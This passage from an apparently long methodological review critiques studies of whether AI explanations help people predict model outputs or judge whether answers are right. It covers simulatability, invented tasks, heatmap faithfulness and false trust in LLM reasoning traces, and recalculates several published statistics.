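González and colleagues objected that practice would not stop people from relying on their beliefs, but they did not mention that Hase and Bansal had balanced the test by whether the model was correct. With that control, a student would have gained nothing by relying on knowledge of the right answer, however accurate the model was on ordinary data. The objection therefore fails on this point, except that a student who shared the model's mistakes would still have had an advantage.

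González and colleagues' objection to withholding explanations at test is stronger. They doubted that people could learn a model's behaviour from a manageable number of examples, and some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned. Forgetting would mainly hide the benefits of explanations, although it could also favour a method whose lessons are easy to remember. González and colleagues also objected that practice and test conditions differed. The difference was deliberate, since the test was meant to show what students had learned about the model. The test with altered inputs is more realistic for users who will always have the explanation on the screen.

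González and colleagues were right that every student predicted first without explanations and then with them. Some improvement could therefore have come from seeing the examples and test inputs twice, and Hase and Bansal went too far in attributing any improvement to the explanations alone. Randomising the order would not work well, because students cannot forget explanations they have seen. A better control would be a group that completes both rounds without explanations. Since all five methods had the same second round, the missing control matters less for comparing them than for deciding whether any of them helped.

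In a later study, *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) kept the two rounds and asked 241 people to predict the output of a model that flagged Amazon reviews unrelated to chocolate bars. Half the test reviews were normal and half anomalous, but the researchers describe no balancing by whether the model was correct. The three groups' average accuracy was between 70% and 76% before they saw explanations and changed by between −3.4 and +0.4 points afterwards.

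The researchers suggested that people could solve the task themselves, and that some had used their own criteria despite repeated reminders to predict the model. The formula makes this plausible. If the model was right about 92% of the time, roughly what its F1 suggests, someone who classified 74% to 81% of reviews correctly would reach the observed scores just by giving their own answers. The result is weak evidence of how much the explanations revealed about the model.

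Participants also ranked explanations written by GPT-3 as more useful than those from SHAP, a feature attribution method. GPT-3 had seen only the review and its classification, not the model it was explaining.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Altered inputs are especially useful for testing written explanations, because these explanations usually state or imply the model's answer to the original question. They also contain general claims that people can apply to other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) called an explanation's ability to support correct predictions of this kind "counterfactual simulatability". A "counterfactual" here is any related question, not necessarily a minimal edit of the original.

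For each explanation, language models wrote a set of related questions. Annotators decided whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implied an answer to each new question. They set aside any question for which it implied nothing. The researchers then asked the original model the remaining questions and calculated two scores:

Precision = questions on which the annotator's inference matches the model's answer ÷ all remaining questions

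Generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

Precision measures whether the explanation leads people to the right expectations, and generality measures how varied those expectations are. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. Precision and generality were almost uncorrelated.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not. The explanation sounded sensible but misdescribed how the model would answer.

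On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 77%, and those from GPT-4 81% to 84%. Writing the reasoning before rather than after the answer made no clear difference. These percentages do not show how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison without them. Someone who knows that pork is uncommon in Morocco might make the same prediction about pork belly without reading the explanation.

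The instructions allowed some of this, because annotators had to follow the explanation where it was relevant but could fill any gaps with their own knowledge. Suppose a model's explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks. An annotator who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model does not classify pigs as omnivores, it may answer no without contradicting its explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues accepted this source of error because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too much work.

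One of their checks gives good evidence that annotators used the explanations. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. If annotators had mostly answered from their own knowledge, misleading explanations should have had much less effect. The check does not show how much annotators relied on normal explanations, which usually agree with what they already believe.

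The study also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility and precision correlated at only about .02, which suggests that training models to produce explanations people like may not make the models more predictable. However, the explanations implied an answer to only about 59% of the generated questions, so each explanation's precision was calculated from a handful of questions. Random variation in those scores would weaken the correlation even if plausible explanations were somewhat more precise.

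### Studies of self-explanations in 2026

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing baseline, which is how well people predict a model's answers without seeing its explanation. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how a "robot", in fact GPT-4, would answer follow-up questions. Participants first saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, and later saw its explanation too. With the explanation, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

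The type of follow-up question had a larger effect than the explanation. Without explanations, people were 82% accurate when the follow-up only changed a quantifier, for instance from "all" to "some", and 36% accurate when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Their comments suggest that many expected the robot to repeat its original answer, which works well when a follow-up barely changes the question. Hase and Bansal had removed the benefit of this shortcut by making the model's prediction change in half the cases.

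The comments also show how an explanation can mislead. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some other workers, and concluded that the robot would judge police officers to be in danger. That was reasonable as a conclusion about the world, but the robot gave a different answer. The average gain was only two points, so misleading cases like this may have cancelled out much of the benefit from helpful explanations, but the sample was too small to measure that reliably.

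Language models used as predictors gained more. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair differed in no more than two features for most subjects. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

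Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalised gain is .09/.30, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the raw improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain is useful for comparing models with different baselines, but the raw improvement shows how many more predictions were right.

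The formula assumes that perfect prediction is possible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model may answer the same question differently between runs. If the model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, even someone who knows it perfectly will be right only 90% of the time. In the example above, the explanation would then have achieved nine of the 20 available points, or 45%. Mayne and colleagues collected a single answer from each model for each case, so some apparent prediction errors may reflect this variation.

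For the models examined individually, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid active intervention. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A predictor that applied the stated principle would have expected the car to continue straight.

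### Information about the task and the model

An explanation can improve predictions by teaching the predictor about the subject instead of the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini predicted how each of three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning behind a model's first answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, depending on the model. A short justification written after the answer improved them by only three to four points.

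Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage. In one case, the passage described an Office of Western Medicine, but the question asked about an Office of Eastern Medicine. The reasoning pointed out the difference, as any careful reader could have, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

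Mayne and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing each model's explanations with those from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations improved predictions more, even when the other models were stronger. This is better evidence than a gain over no explanation, because a predictor can also learn about the subject from another model's explanation. Together, the two studies suggest that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but that comparing predictions with and without explanations can greatly exaggerate how much.

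Participants can also predict how a model will respond to altered inputs by guessing what a sensible model would do. If a patient's age changes from 45 to 65, a participant may predict a switch to "heart disease" because age is a known risk factor, whether or not the explanation mentioned it. Subtracting the no-explanation score removes the effect of such guesses if people make them equally often in both conditions. But an explanation that mentions age may prompt more of them by reminding people of what they already believe. Comparing it with an equally sensible explanation from another model would help separate this reminder effect from what people learn about the model.

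### Using AI in place of participants

Replacing human participants with a simple trained program removes human beliefs from the test. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained programs to predict a model's output from the material that participants would see. On the income task, a program trained on 16 examples predicted the output correctly 94% of the time with LIME, 89% with Anchor and 82% without explanations. The three conditions ranked in the same order in Hase and Bansal's human results.

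That agreement is less impressive than it appears. The programs saw the explanation of each test input, which Hase and Bansal had withheld from participants because it could reveal the answer. The human results also combined predictions about new and altered inputs, while the programs' results covered only new ones.

In another experiment, Chen, Johnson and colleagues had a program and crowdworkers predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. Given LIME explanations, the program, which was trained on 1,000 examples, was right 99.7% of the time, but the crowdworkers were right 69.4% of the time. Such programs can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether people will find it or let their beliefs override it.

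Language models, by contrast, have prior knowledge of their own in these tests, and they may make the same mistakes as the model they are predicting because they learned from similar text. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 30 points and of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger judge already predicted GPT-4 better without explanations, so it had less room to improve. How useful an explanation appeared therefore depended heavily on the judge.

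Some of the weaker judge's gain may not reflect better understanding. AI judges could decline to guess, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% without explanations on one type of yes-or-no question. If refusals counted as errors, an explanation could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to answer.

How well AI judges represent people depends on the task. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They instructed everyone to judge what the explanation implied, which limited the influence of other beliefs. In the study with volunteers, where people could predict the robot's answer however they liked, the AI judge gave the same yes-or-no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

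Researchers could measure the belief-only strategy directly by asking each predictor, human or AI, for its own answer to every test question. They could then score predictions separately where that answer agrees with the model's and where it differs. Someone who relies only on belief gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so the two scores average 50% even if that person makes the same mistakes as the model. People would need to give their own answers well before or after the test, so that being asked for them does not encourage people to rely on their beliefs when predicting. With a language model, researchers can ask in a separate session.

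## Experiments in invented tasks where participants have no prior beliefs

Another way to control for prior beliefs is to choose a task about which participants have none, as González and colleagues recommended. The belief-only strategy then does no better than guessing. Balancing correct and incorrect model predictions in the test has the same effect, but participants keep their beliefs about which evidence should matter. An invented task removes most of those beliefs too, since participants have no opinion on whether "feature A" deserves more weight than "feature B". They still have beliefs about how competent AI systems are, and they can form new beliefs about the task if they receive feedback.

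### Aliens, letters and apartments

In early experiments of this kind, participants answered questions about imaginary aliens. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), they checked whether medicines suited the aliens, so that what they knew about human medicine could not affect their answers. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a larger version, in which some participants dealt with medicines and others with meals. The explanation was a list of rules that an AI system had supposedly learned. For example, one rule recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. Every question concerned a new alien, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains or spices, so that everyone had the same information.

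Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it. Each extra defined concept slowed correct answers by about six seconds, and each extra line by about one second. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated a concept in full than when they defined it once and then used its name. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy.

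The results for meals and medicines were very similar. Of 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one of the two settings, 19 had the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive for medicines. Lage and colleagues suggested that general principles for designing explanations may therefore exist. However, they had built the two settings as exact parallels, and both the meals and the medicines were fictional, so the agreement is weak evidence about real medicine. The analysis also covered only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Since the explanation was the complete rule, the experiments measured how quickly people can apply written rules and could not show whether people would follow a rule that conflicted with their own opinion.

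In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) used numbers labelled a, b, c and so on as inputs, with no story about aliens or anything else. They asked 1,000 people to work through a model's calculation by hand, and then to say what the output would be after one number changed slightly. Only the first task provided blank spaces for the calculation. As in Hase and Bansal's test, half of the changes altered the output. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

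| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

The 54% for the neural network was not significantly different from chance. Slack and colleagues acknowledged that their generic data could not show how well people understand a model in the field where they will use it. A doctor who makes an arithmetic mistake might catch it on seeing a healthy patient come out as high-risk, but a value such as a = −85 gives participants no similar way to notice a mistake.

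*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead used a familiar task, estimating the prices of New York apartments, because many people have considered buying a home. The about 1,000 participants who had a model's help all saw the same apartments and predictions. The displays differed only in whether the model used two features or eight and whether its calculation was shown. Participants still had prior beliefs about prices, but random assignment should have made those beliefs similar on average across the groups, so differences between the groups came from the displays.

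New York prices could still have been unfamiliar to people living elsewhere in the United States. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten to bring them close to the national median. The main results were the same. People predicted the model's output best when they could see how the two-feature version calculated prices, but seeing this did not make them follow its predictions more closely when estimating prices themselves.

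Another of their findings could not have come from an alien experiment, because participants needed to know something about homes to correct the model. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued this apartment too highly. Participants who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them, and in a later experiment the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

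### What an explanation can teach someone with no intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues explain formally why such knowledge matters. As before, Y is the correct answer, Ŷ is the model's answer, and Z indicates whether the model is wrong. The model, g, calculates Ŷ from an input X. An explanation method calculates an explanation, E, from the model alone, as LIME and gradient methods do. H stands for a person's intuitions about the task, which may be wrong.

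Their first theorem covers cases where the model's answer is hidden. In these cases, an explanation can help people predict Ŷ even if they have no intuitions about the task. Both E and Ŷ depend on g, so people can learn something about Ŷ from E that they could not learn from the input alone. The theorem describes what a perfectly rational person could learn and does not guarantee that real people will learn it.

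Their second theorem covers cases where people can see the model's answer. Without intuitions about the task, an explanation cannot then improve their knowledge of the correct answer or of the model's errors beyond what they gain from seeing Ŷ. The reason is that the explanation has no connection to the correct answer except through the input and the model:

P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that Ŷ is the best answer the model can provide. A person who knows nothing about the task should therefore copy it every time, and the person and model together cannot be more accurate than the model alone.

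Their example is an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball" whenever the model answers "sports", the alien can learn to predict that answer. But the alien cannot know whether articles containing that string of letters really are about sports.

The alien can learn something about the risk of error from accurate confidence scores, because an answer given with 55% confidence is more likely to be wrong than one given with 99%. But with two possible answers, the model's answer is still more likely to be right than the alternative in both cases, so the scores would not change the alien's decisions. The second theorem is therefore more convincing as a claim about decisions than as a claim about everything a person might learn about errors.

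People with intuitions can do better than the model, or worse. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and the explanations for 20 reviews highlight a word that seems irrelevant. A reader reverses the model's answer on those 20 and accepts it on the rest:

If 12 of the 20 answers were wrong: 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 correct

If 2 of the 20 answers were wrong: 80 + 2 − 18 = 64 correct

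The alien cannot tell which words seem irrelevant and scores 80 by copying the model. The benefit of the explanation therefore depends on whether the reader's intuition about the word is right.

That intuition can fail. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that gave weight to the word "Chicago", which most people would consider irrelevant. The word was a useful clue because the fake reviews came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street. The researchers suggest telling users how often the model is right when it relies on such a word. Explanations could then teach people something new about the task, as well as let them apply what they already believe.

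The theorems imply that invented tasks are suitable for testing forward prediction but not for testing whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. In the latter kind of test, even an excellent explanation should fail to help, so researchers could not use the results to rank explanation methods. The theorems apply to people judging single cases with fixed intuitions, whereas participants who receive feedback on many cases can learn about the task. People without intuitions also do not behave exactly like the rational alien. In the experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants who did not know the feature names still rejected some of the model's answers.

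### Varying how faithful an explanation is

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward prediction to test whether people understand an AI better when its explanations are more faithful. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines, each plotting a sequence of 200 values. The researchers generated each line at random, then added a peak or a valley, 30 values wide, at a random position. A simulated AI put lines with an added peak in Class A and lines with an added valley in Class B. The added peak or valley was hard to pick out because the lines also had random ones of similar size. A heatmap used shading to mark the supposedly important part of the line.

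Even a perfect heatmap showed only where the feature had been added, not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it did not reveal the AI's answer. People still had to examine the line and work out the rule. This avoids a weakness of the reading-comprehension experiment by González and colleagues, where the highlighted words could include the model's answer.

Baer and colleagues made some heatmaps less faithful by moving the highlighted region sideways, so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added feature instead of 100%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Each participant saw only one level of overlap. Participants completed 20 training trials, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

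| Overlap with the added feature | Participants | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Going from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 8.1 points. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

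Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation no longer matter. But guessing gets about half the answers right, and at 70% overlap participants were already only about four points above that, so accuracy had little room to fall. The two earlier falls, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, were also similar in size. A steady decline that stopped near chance would look much the same as a threshold, and four levels are too few to distinguish them.

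Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully faithful heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, a score that guessing would produce only about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less faithful explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some people may not have understood the heatmap at all, since 23 of the 200 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting and not the line underneath.

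Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully faithful heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The wrong descriptions included overall trends and how much the line varied. Some of these nine may have learned to associate a shape with a class but been unable to put it into words. Others may have found a different cue that usually worked. Good predictions are therefore evidence that someone has learned something about a model, but they don't prove that they know its rule, even when prior beliefs cannot have helped.

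Participants also rated the explanations and their own understanding. With fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%, where almost nobody could describe the rule. Ratings correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 in the group with fully faithful heatmaps, depending on the statement, and mostly close to zero in the other groups. Even with fully faithful heatmaps, ratings were related to accuracy only among people who predicted well. These analyses were exploratory, and splitting the group left fewer than 30 people in each subgroup.

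Participants had no prior beliefs about the right answer, so such beliefs could hardly have distorted these ratings. Ratings can therefore be a poor guide to understanding even when prior beliefs are controlled for.

Every group in the study saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the less faithful ones misled people or just failed to help. The AI also always followed the true rule, so a heatmap that was right about the AI was also right about the task, which isn't always true with a real model. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately, which would show what people do when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning.

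### Why experiments with images gave different results

Earlier experiments on faithfulness mostly used images, where participants can often recognise what they see without help. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports that heatmaps that scored better on automated tests did not make people more accurate when classifying images with an AI. According to Baer and colleagues, participants often succeeded even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, which suggests that they had recognised the object themselves.

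Recognition may also have affected forward prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* found no clear link between automated faithfulness scores and how well people predicted an image classifier's outputs. For some sets of images, people's predictions were worse with the higher-scoring explanations. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment on identifying birds, gives more direct evidence that knowledge can make up for a bad explanation. Wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy, especially among those who were not bird experts.

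Recognition is only one possible reason Baer and colleagues found an effect of faithfulness when the two studies of automated scores did not. Those studies compared real explanation methods, whose heatmaps also differed in complexity and in how much they highlighted. The differences in faithfulness were also often small, whereas Baer and colleagues compared levels as far apart as 100% and 55%. Repeating their experiment with pictures of familiar objects, and moving the highlights by the same amounts, would show how much recognition contributes.

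### The cost of removing prior beliefs

Some of what doctors and judges know about their cases makes explanations useful to them. A radiologist can use a heatmap on a scan to check whether a model for detecting prostate cancer relied on the prostate, but someone who doesn't know the anatomy can't. A list of simple rules might therefore do better than the heatmap in an experiment about imaginary aliens and worse in a hospital.

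An invented task also excludes the mistaken beliefs that people bring to real tasks. Suppose a judge believes that older people seldom reoffend, and gives this belief too much weight. An explanation that highlights a defendant's age will probably seem convincing to the judge, even when the model is wrong. A method that often highlights age may therefore lead to more bad decisions than one that highlights less intuitive features. An experiment with features called A and B would not reveal this difference.

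Baer and colleagues defend controlled tasks as a minimum requirement, arguing that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they cannot help people predict an AI when no other knowledge is available. This is reasonable for explanations that people have to understand from scratch, but it may not hold in general. According to the second theorem of Chen, Feng and colleagues, explanations help people catch errors only in combination with intuitions about the task, so an explanation could fail in an invented task and still help an expert who knows what to look for. More than half of the participants with fully faithful heatmaps failed to reach 80% accuracy, but some of them might have succeeded with a kind of graph they read every day.

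Success in an invented task is also limited evidence that an explanation method will work in practice, because real users may ignore a clear explanation that conflicts with their beliefs. Results may differ even between two familiar tasks, as they seemed to for LIME in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which tested it on incomes and film reviews. A ranking of methods from an invented task is therefore a weak basis for choosing one for a clinic or a court without testing it there.

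Researchers could keep much of the control of an invented task by comparing explanation methods twice, once with the real feature names and once with letters. If the model, cases and explanations stay the same, a change in the methods' ranking beyond chance must come from what people know or believe about the names. Chen, Feng and colleagues changed the names in this way but used only one style of explanation, so they had no ranking to compare. With two methods, researchers could also separate cases where common intuition is right from cases where it is wrong, to distinguish useful knowledge from misleading belief.

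This design works best for tables of features. Replacing the words of a text with letters would remove most of the meaning of a written explanation, so experiments on written explanations usually have to use material that participants already have beliefs about.

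## Experiments on explanations written by language models

Researchers who test written explanations can limit the influence of prior beliefs by choosing questions that participants cannot answer themselves. The explanations usually state the model's answer, so researchers mostly ask participants whether that answer is right.

An explanation informs readers if it helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If it makes them accept more of both, it has only persuaded them. This is a serious risk with language models, which can write fluent, sensible-sounding arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones.

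### Exam problems that participants could rarely solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement, on top of a fixed $3.

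There were five displays, each seen by 25 people:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the text it had produced before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace, similar to what AI companies often show users
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of up to 250 words, arguing that it was right
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving up to 250 words of reasons why it might be right and up to 250 words of reasons why it might be wrong

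Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations from the problem and the answer, without seeing R1's reasoning.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct.

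| Display | Answers accepted | False trust | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% |

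(False trust and precision should add up to 100%, but the published figures are off by up to one point.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In their figures, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the high false trust to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without help. But if people judged better with a trace or a one-sided explanation, the text must have contained some useful information.

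The argument for two-sided explanations is that people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with them (67.7% and 46.9%) than with the answer alone (60.4% and 54.2%). Reasoning summaries also improved both rates, to 66.0% and 51.0%, although Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only display that did. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged at 54.0%.

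### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones (d′) from how readily they accept any answer (c). Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, F, follows from precision and recall:

F = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For one-sided explanations, F is .750 × .438 / .562, or about .58. Palod and colleagues do not report d′ or c, so the figures below are calculated from the published precision and recall. A more negative c means greater readiness to accept.

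| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | .19 | −.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | .46 | −.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | .54 | −.19 |
| Reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | .32 | −.21 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | .57 | −.42 |

On this measure, people distinguished right from wrong answers about as well with reasoning traces as with two-sided explanations, and nearly as well with one-sided ones. Measured by c, traces and one-sided explanations made people more willing to accept answers in general, while two-sided explanations did not. The results therefore fit the claim that two-sided explanations improved discrimination without making people more lenient, but they don't support the broader claim that only two-sided explanations improve discrimination.

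Even the narrower claim is uncertain because there were only about 200 judgements per display. The difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and the answer alone is about 13 judgements. If every judgement were independent, the 95% margin of error would be roughly ±.35 for each d′ and ±.5 for the difference between two displays. The largest difference in the table is .38. The data are therefore too imprecise to rank the explanations or to establish firmly that any of them improved sensitivity.

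The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Every participant saw the same four problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, plus four drawn at random. Half of all judgements of wrong answers were therefore about the same two problems, so one unusually convincing explanation could noticeably change a display's results.

Accepting answers more readily can help or hurt people's judgments, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study. If the model was right 90% of the time, people with reasoning traces would judge 72% of answers correctly, and people with two-sided explanations 66%. If the model was right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 52% and 56%. False trust also depends on the model's accuracy, and would fall to about 7% for both displays if the model was right 90% of the time.

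Adding counterarguments may mainly have made people more cautious. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers, with little change in d′. In an example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The reasons for doubt listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, without identifying any in the answer, and similar text could cast doubt on almost any answer. Showing another group one-sided explanations with a plain warning that the AI was often wrong would have tested whether the specific counterarguments mattered.

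### Helpfulness ratings and familiarity with the problem

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. The one-sided explanations came from a model that had no access to R1's reasoning, so they could only describe how someone might reach the answer. Participants evidently rated plausibility, although the question was about faithfulness. The traces came from the model that produced the answer, but Palod and colleagues cite evidence that they may not reflect its computation either.

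When participants called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Palod and colleagues infer that people become worse at catching errors as explanations become more convincing. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so those who had already decided it was right may have rated its trace more favourably, which would be belief bias from a belief formed during the task. We can't determine from these results whether the traces persuaded participants to accept the answers or accepting the answers made the traces seem helpful.

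Some participants knew, or thought they knew, the answers. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives the accuracy of their judgements.

| Display | Knew it immediately | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
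| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone, presumably because they could compare it with their own. Two-sided explanations may have made them doubt correct knowledge, but there are probably too few judgements to tell. Palod and colleagues do not say how many judgements each percentage covers, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 out of 13. Among people who could not solve the problem, full traces led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust than two-sided explanations.

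Palod and colleagues used problems so hard that participants had few prior beliefs about the answers. Their experiment therefore tests how readily people accept AI answers and how well they distinguish good ones from bad, but it does not test belief bias. It could have done so on a small scale, because participants who claimed to know a solution gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Palod and colleagues do not report whether these participants more often accepted answers that matched their own, or found the explanations of those answers more helpful.

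### Recording people's own answers first

A test of belief bias has to compare how people react to explanations that agree with their beliefs and to explanations that do not. Researchers can make this comparison if they first ask participants for their own answer, but many studies that do so measure only how often participants switch to the AI's answer. Frequent switching shows that people are ready to accept what an AI tells them, but not that they judge an explanation by whether they agree with its conclusion.

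Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked 124 American crowdworkers to label news extracts as left, centre or right. Each person read three extracts about the same story, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, without seeing the publishers' names. They labelled each extract and rated their confidence. Then they saw a label from GPT-4o, with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in three points, and answered again.

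GPT-4o's labels matched the publishers' usual leanings only 49% of the time. Participants agreed with GPT-4o on 61% of extracts at first and 72% afterwards, but the share of their labels that matched the publishers' leanings stayed at 47%. Wang and colleagues stress that labelling an article by its publisher's leaning is only a convention, since a left-leaning outlet can print a neutral article.

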